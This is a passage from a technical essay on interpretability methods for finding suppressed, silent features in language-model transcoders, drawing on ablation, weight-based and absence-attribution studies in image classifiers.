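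Ablation can reveal a silent feature only if something was suppressing it. The decline feature R = 3Q, which fires on private questions, is silent on an ordinary question because nothing promotes it, so removing other features will not activate it. The refusal feature in Qwen3-1.7B may be silent on obscure questions for the same reason.

#### Ranking features by distance from the threshold

Ranking silent features by how close they came to firing takes less compute. It needs only one run, because a transcoder has to compute every feature's pre-activation to determine which features are active. The table shows this ranking for an ordinary question about a known person, with every threshold at zero.

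| Silent feature | Positive input | Negative input | Distance below threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R, for private questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A recipe feature | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | −5 | 1 |
| D, if K's weight to it were −50 | 4 | −50 | 46 |

R comes first only because it receives no input, and every other feature with no input would tie with it. D ties with the recipe feature. If K suppressed D ten times as strongly, D would fall far down the list, although its silence would matter just as much. The ranking therefore places features that nearly fired by accident above features that the model firmly shut off.

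Ranking features by positive input alone would work better here, since only D has any. Each feature's score would then reflect how strongly it would fire if nothing pushed it down. In a real model, though, a silent feature can have hundreds of small, meaningless positive inputs, so some irrelevant features would also score highly.

### When two features suppress the same one

Ablating one feature at a time fails if D has two suppressors, for the same reason that noising missed K and L. Let K1 mean "known entity" and K2 mean "known answer", two groups of features that both inhibit "can't answer" in Haiku:

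D = max(0, 4 − 5K1 − 5K2)

Both are at 1 on the Jordan question.

| Ablated | Pre-activation of D | Activation of D | Score of the answer, O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −6 | 0 | 3 |
| K1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| K2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| K1 and K2 | 4 | 4 | −5 |

D stays off when the researcher removes only one of the two suppressors, so the search doesn't list it. Ranking by distance does worse than before, because the second suppressor moves D from 1 below its threshold to 6 below.

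Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If only one child had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so removing one rock at a time would make it seem that neither mattered.

Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause keeps another from having any effect. Backup attention heads, for example, take over only when the main head fails. A researcher can find the main head by ablating it and then look for heads that start to matter. With overdetermination, the first ablation changes nothing, so it doesn't show the researcher what to ablate next.

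Mueller notes that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model when he wrote. He adds that causes usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference on its own. This is less reassuring for silent features, because contributions to a silent feature add up below its threshold, where they affect neither its activation nor the output. For example, removing K1 raises D's pre-activation by 5 points and changes nothing else. A search should therefore record changes in pre-activation as well as which features switch on.

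#### Searching over sets

Testing every combination of active features would find D, but it would take too many runs, since the 2,350 active features form about 2.8 million pairs and 2.2 billion groups of three. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, in which the researcher repeatedly removes whichever component has the largest effect. If the researcher measures the effect on the answer's score, the search stalls at the first step, because removing either K1 or K2 alone leaves the score at 3. If they instead measure the effect on D's pre-activation, that value reaches 4 in two steps. However, the researcher must either already know to look at D or run the search for every silent feature.

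Ablating whole supernodes would be more practical, because if the researcher removes only one feature, a related one may continue the suppression. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited several known-name features together on the Karpathy question, and Haiku eventually declined to answer. Grouping features by meaning requires much less of a hypothesis than picking out a silent feature, but ablating the groups one at a time would still miss suppressors that the researcher puts in different groups, as might happen with K1 and K2.

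Mueller also recommends both ablating active components and injecting inactive ones. Injecting D at 4 lowers the answer's score to −5, regardless of how many suppressors D has. But injection works better on a shortlist, because injecting every silent feature would take 300 million runs on a ten-token prompt, and a "Copenhagen" feature would pass the test.

#### Links that matter only locally

The link from K1 to D has no effect on the output when the researcher tests it alone, so a method that keeps only components that change the output will drop it. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local links, and gives an example from the sparse feature circuits that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M. A circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" that had no incoming edges. Mueller repeated the analysis, this time targeting that feature's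 activation instead of the model's output. The new circuit showed how the feature arose, from detectors for single numbers through detectors for lists of numbers to detectors for increasing sequences.

A researcher who suspects that D is involved can likewise change the target to D's pre-activation. Tracing back from there gives edges of −5 from both K1 and K2, even though neither has a measurable effect alone. The resulting graph is larger and less focused. Mueller's graph also included features for citations, which may only have reflected the texts he used.

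One feature can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first changing the output overall. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, ablating K may switch on D, which may lower the answer's score, but the score stays the same if the ablation also raises it by another route. Researchers should therefore measure the effect of K on the output directly.

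### Are the features that switch on artefacts?

Work on image classifiers treats units that switch on during an experiment as a sign that something has gone wrong. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) studies maps that mark the pixels responsible for a classifier's decision. The usual test adds pixels to a blank image, starting with the most important, and measures how quickly the classifier becomes confident in its original answer. Zhang and McMillan built a method that optimises a map directly for this score, and it scored higher than every existing method.

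They then checked whether the classifier reached its answer in the same way. They zeroed the channels (groups of units that detect one pattern across an image) that had supported the original prediction, until its probability fell below half, and repeated the test. On two standard networks, the optimised maps kept 79% and 82% of their score, while the maps from established methods kept between 36% and 46%. The optimised maps relied mostly on channels that had not supported the original decision. The same optimisation could make an all-black image produce a requested label for 93% to 100% of labels across five convolutional networks.

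Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. One of their remedies blocks any optimisation step that would raise the activation of a unit that was inactive on the original image. With this rule, black images produced the requested label at most 0.4% of the time on the same five networks.

A rule like this would defeat a search for silent features. In the small network, it would keep D at zero when the researcher ablates K, so the answer's score would stay at 3 and K would seem not to matter. Zhang and McMillan use partly blank images to test an explanation of how the classifier processed the complete one, so a newly active unit means the test is now measuring a different computation. But a researcher looking for silent features wants to know what the model would have done otherwise, and a newly active unit can be the answer.

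The researcher can satisfy both aims by running each ablation twice, once with silent features free to switch on and once with them held at zero. Ablating K gives −5 in the first case and 3 in the second. The 8-point difference is the part of K's effect that depends on silent features switching on, and the second result shows what K contributed through features that were already active.

Some woken features will still be artefacts. The risk grows when a researcher searches over many sets of ablations for one that changes the output, because an optimiser can easily drive an output without any relevant evidence, as the black-image result shows. As a control, the researcher can ablate random active features, matched in number and size. Features that wake just as often under the control are probably responding to the disruption. The researcher can also check whether a woken feature reaches the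 same activation on ordinary text. If it never does, it is weak evidence about what the model would normally have done.

Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that their measures have no threshold for when a change in internal activity counts as a different computation, and that zeroing channels can create unnatural states. All their experiments use image classifiers, so it is unknown how much rerouting happens when researchers ablate transcoder features.

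### Reading inhibition from the weights

A researcher can use global weights to find which features K inhibits without needing an input on which those features fire. For two features in a cross-layer transcoder, the global weight is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between. On the known-name prompt, the researcher would list the strongest negative weights from each active feature and find the −5 from K to D. This takes little compute. A token position in Haiku has about 235 active features, each with weights to at most 30 million others, so the researcher would compute at most about 7 billion weights without running the model again.

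Interference makes it difficult to find silent features without a second prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call it a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single prompts to explanations of the whole model, and say that avoiding it was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. An attribution graph avoids much of the interference by ignoring inactive features, which is also why it omits D.

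#### What interference looks like in a trained model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measured interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections among tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. They then scored connections on effectiveness, which is how much a connection changes the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness, which is how much the model's prediction error rises when they remove the connection.

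The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make the model's predictions worse. Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised the prediction error by just 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats.

The size of a weight is a poor guide to whether it matters, since helpful and harmful connections occur at every size. Its sign can also mislead. One feature fires strongly on newline tokens and weakly on certain other whitespace tokens, yet its strongest negative weights come from whitespace tokens. Someone who read those weights as suppression would expect the feature to be inactive in places where it sometimes fires.

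#### Weighting by expected attribution

Besides the target-weighted filter that turned the weight from K to D into zero, Ameisen and colleagues describe a simpler one, expected residual attribution:

expected attribution = w(s→t) × average of [a(s), counted only where t is active].

It has the same flaw. If every name is either fully known or fully unknown, K is never active where D is, so the expected attribution is zero.

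Inhibition can show up in attributions when it is only partial. Suppose a third of names are unknown (K = 0), a third half-familiar (K = 0.5) and a third known (K = 1), so that D is 4, 1.5 and 0 respectively. The expected attribution from K to D is then −0.83 and the target-weighted version is −0.68, compared with a true weight of −5. Only the half-familiar names contribute to these attributions. The filters therefore discard more of an inhibitory connection when it silences its target more reliably.

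The target-weighted version has other problems. Ameisen and colleagues found that it gives high scores to many connections with extremely small weights, so the statistics of which features fire together can matter more than the weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) concludes that the target-weighted version is less reliable as a weight-based method because it depends on the chosen dataset.

#### A counterfactual version

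*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses a counterfactual variant of its effectiveness measure for some weights, which the researchers say helps to handle inhibition. One simple way to build such a measure is to ask how much more the target would have fired without the source's contribution:

suppression = average of [activation of t without s's contribution − actual activation of t]

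If half of the names are known and half unknown, removing K's contribution raises D from 0 to 4 on the known names and changes nothing on the unknown ones, so the average suppression is 2. For the recipe feature at −1, removing the one negative input only brings it up to its threshold, so the suppression is 0. Unlike the two earlier measures, this one separates a reliable inhibitor from interference. But it fails when two suppressors, K1 and K2, both recognise a name, because removing either one's contribution leaves D off and both score 0.

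Helpfulness should also detect an inhibitor, because removing the connection from K to D would switch D on for known names and make the predictions worse. But helpfulness is easy to compute only for connections that lead straight to the output. The researchers say it takes a lot of compute for connections into a feature, which are the ones that can suppress that feature. Their study also uses a one-layer model, which has no connections between transcoder features, so it contains no case like K and D.

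#### Avoiding co-activation altogether

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) maps the channels between a model's components from the geometry of its weight matrices, without running the model on any input. It therefore can't discard an inhibitor just because the inhibitor never fires alongside its target. But it includes every channel that the weights permit, so a researcher still has to establish which ones the model uses.

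Another approach is to train models with fewer connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies models in which training has forced most weights to zero, and examines what each remaining weight does without first choosing a behaviour to explain. This suits the study of inhibition, because a researcher could find a suppressing weight before anyone noticed its effect on an output. This approach does not help explain an existing dense model such as Haiku.

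### Studying one unit over many other inputs

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, have gone furthest in testing how much absences matter, though only in image classifiers. They say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation:

activation with the concept < activation without it

The comparison keeps the rest of the input fixed. A neuron can encode a concept's absence if it has a negative weight from a detector for the concept and a positive input that otherwise keeps it active. In the small network, D encodes the absence of a recognised name because K suppresses it and the token keeps it on. The answer's score encodes the absence of D.

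Standard attribution methods credit only what is in the image. A classifier may identify an Irish setter partly because the picture contains no spaniel's snout, but no pixels in the picture can receive credit for that absence. Hesse and colleagues therefore use non-target attribution, which computes the attribution for "Irish setter" on pictures of other things. On a picture of a spaniel, the snout gets a negative score because it counts against "Irish setter".

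They also adapt feature visualisation, which normally searches for the inputs that activate a neuron most. They instead search for those that activate it least, because these contain whatever suppresses it. They use the neuron's value before the activation function, since after it, suppressing inputs and irrelevant inputs both give zero.

The same idea applies to the small network. On the known name, attribution credits the answer's score only to the token. On an unknown name, D's attribution to the same score is −8. Minimising D's pre-activation over inputs then leads to known names, which reveals K.

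#### Pasting patches into ImageNet pictures

Hesse and colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a small square from another picture into a corner. The table shows the average activation.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
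| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches lowered activation much more than random patches did in the two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50. The effect was smaller in ViT-B/16, a transformer. It was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. The definition covers any neuron that some pattern can suppress, so these counts are less surprising than they look. They do not measure how often an absence determines the classifier's answer.

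A further experiment on ResNet-50 measured this more directly. For each correctly classified picture, the researchers found the most important channel and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the picture's border. This changed the classifier's answer for 84% of pictures, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another breed's snout also adds evidence for that breed. When the researchers kept every neuron from rising above its original activation, the answer changed for only 8.2% of pictures, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

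Suppression therefore had a real effect, but most of the 84% seems to have depended on neurons that became more active. Hesse and colleagues consider the 8.2% a conservative estimate because they chose patches using only one channel. Their restriction, like Zhang and McMillan's similar one, isolates what the patches suppressed by excluding whatever they activated, which is part of what a researcher searching for silent features wants to find.

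#### A bias that depends on absence

Hesse and colleagues also showed that ignoring absences can cause practical problems. They trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions after adding a coloured patch to every benign image and to no malignant one, so the classifier could use the patch as a shortcut. The standard correction penalises the classifier during training if the patch counts towards the right answer, "benign". Their version also penalises it if the patch counts against "malignant". The table shows accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

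| Training | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Presence only | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Presence and absence | 89% | 81% | 59% |

With the standard correction, the classifier relied less on the patch to call a lesion benign, but it still seemed to treat the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy. It identified only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch. Penalising reliance on both the presence and the absence of a patch raised this to 43%. On images without patches, the corrected classifier matched the 81% accuracy of one trained on unbiased images, and the researchers conclude that they had removed the bias. The last column suggests that some of it remained, since moving the patches to malignant images still cut accuracy to 59%. The extra penalty helped a vision transformer less, raising accuracy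 on that test from 56% to 60%.

Non-target attribution roughly doubled the computation in this experiment, which had only two classes, and the computation grows with the number of classes. On ImageNet, the researchers saved time by finding the least activating patches first and computing attributions only for the pictures that contained them. The negative scores averaged 178, compared with 112 for random pictures. The scores for random pictures show how noisy the method is, so a negative score does not prove that the classifier relies on an absence.

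#### What would change for a language model

Hesse and colleagues suggest that non-target attribution could reveal which concepts inhibit a language model's next token, but they leave this to future work. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so the non-target inputs are pictures from other classes. A language model has no such list. Tracing the score of "Basketball" on arbitrary text would turn up every feature that promotes some other word, including "Copenhagen". The researcher would have to restrict the search to texts that resemble the original prompt, such as questions about people's professions, and include some with invented names. Choosing these texts requires a guess about what kind of text matters, though a broader one than choosing a single second prompt.

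The patch experiment has no close equivalent in text. Adding a square to the corner of a photograph leaves most of the picture intact, but inserting a phrase shifts the later tokens and can change the meaning of the whole sentence. Injecting a feature at a chosen position would be more controlled. The attribution method would also have to account for attention, since a concept can lower a token's score by changing where the model attends.

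The texts that give a transcoder feature its lowest pre-activations may contain the feature's suppressors, or the low values may reflect interference. The transcoder's training loss depends on the feature's activation, which is zero everywhere below the threshold, so training does little to make the pre-activation lower when the feature is strongly suppressed than when it is irrelevant. A researcher could check by ablating the features that push it down on those texts and seeing whether it fires.

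Confirming that a feature is a suppressor would show only how it behaves in general. To learn whether its silence affected the answer to the original prompt, the researcher would still have to inject the feature while running the model on that prompt.
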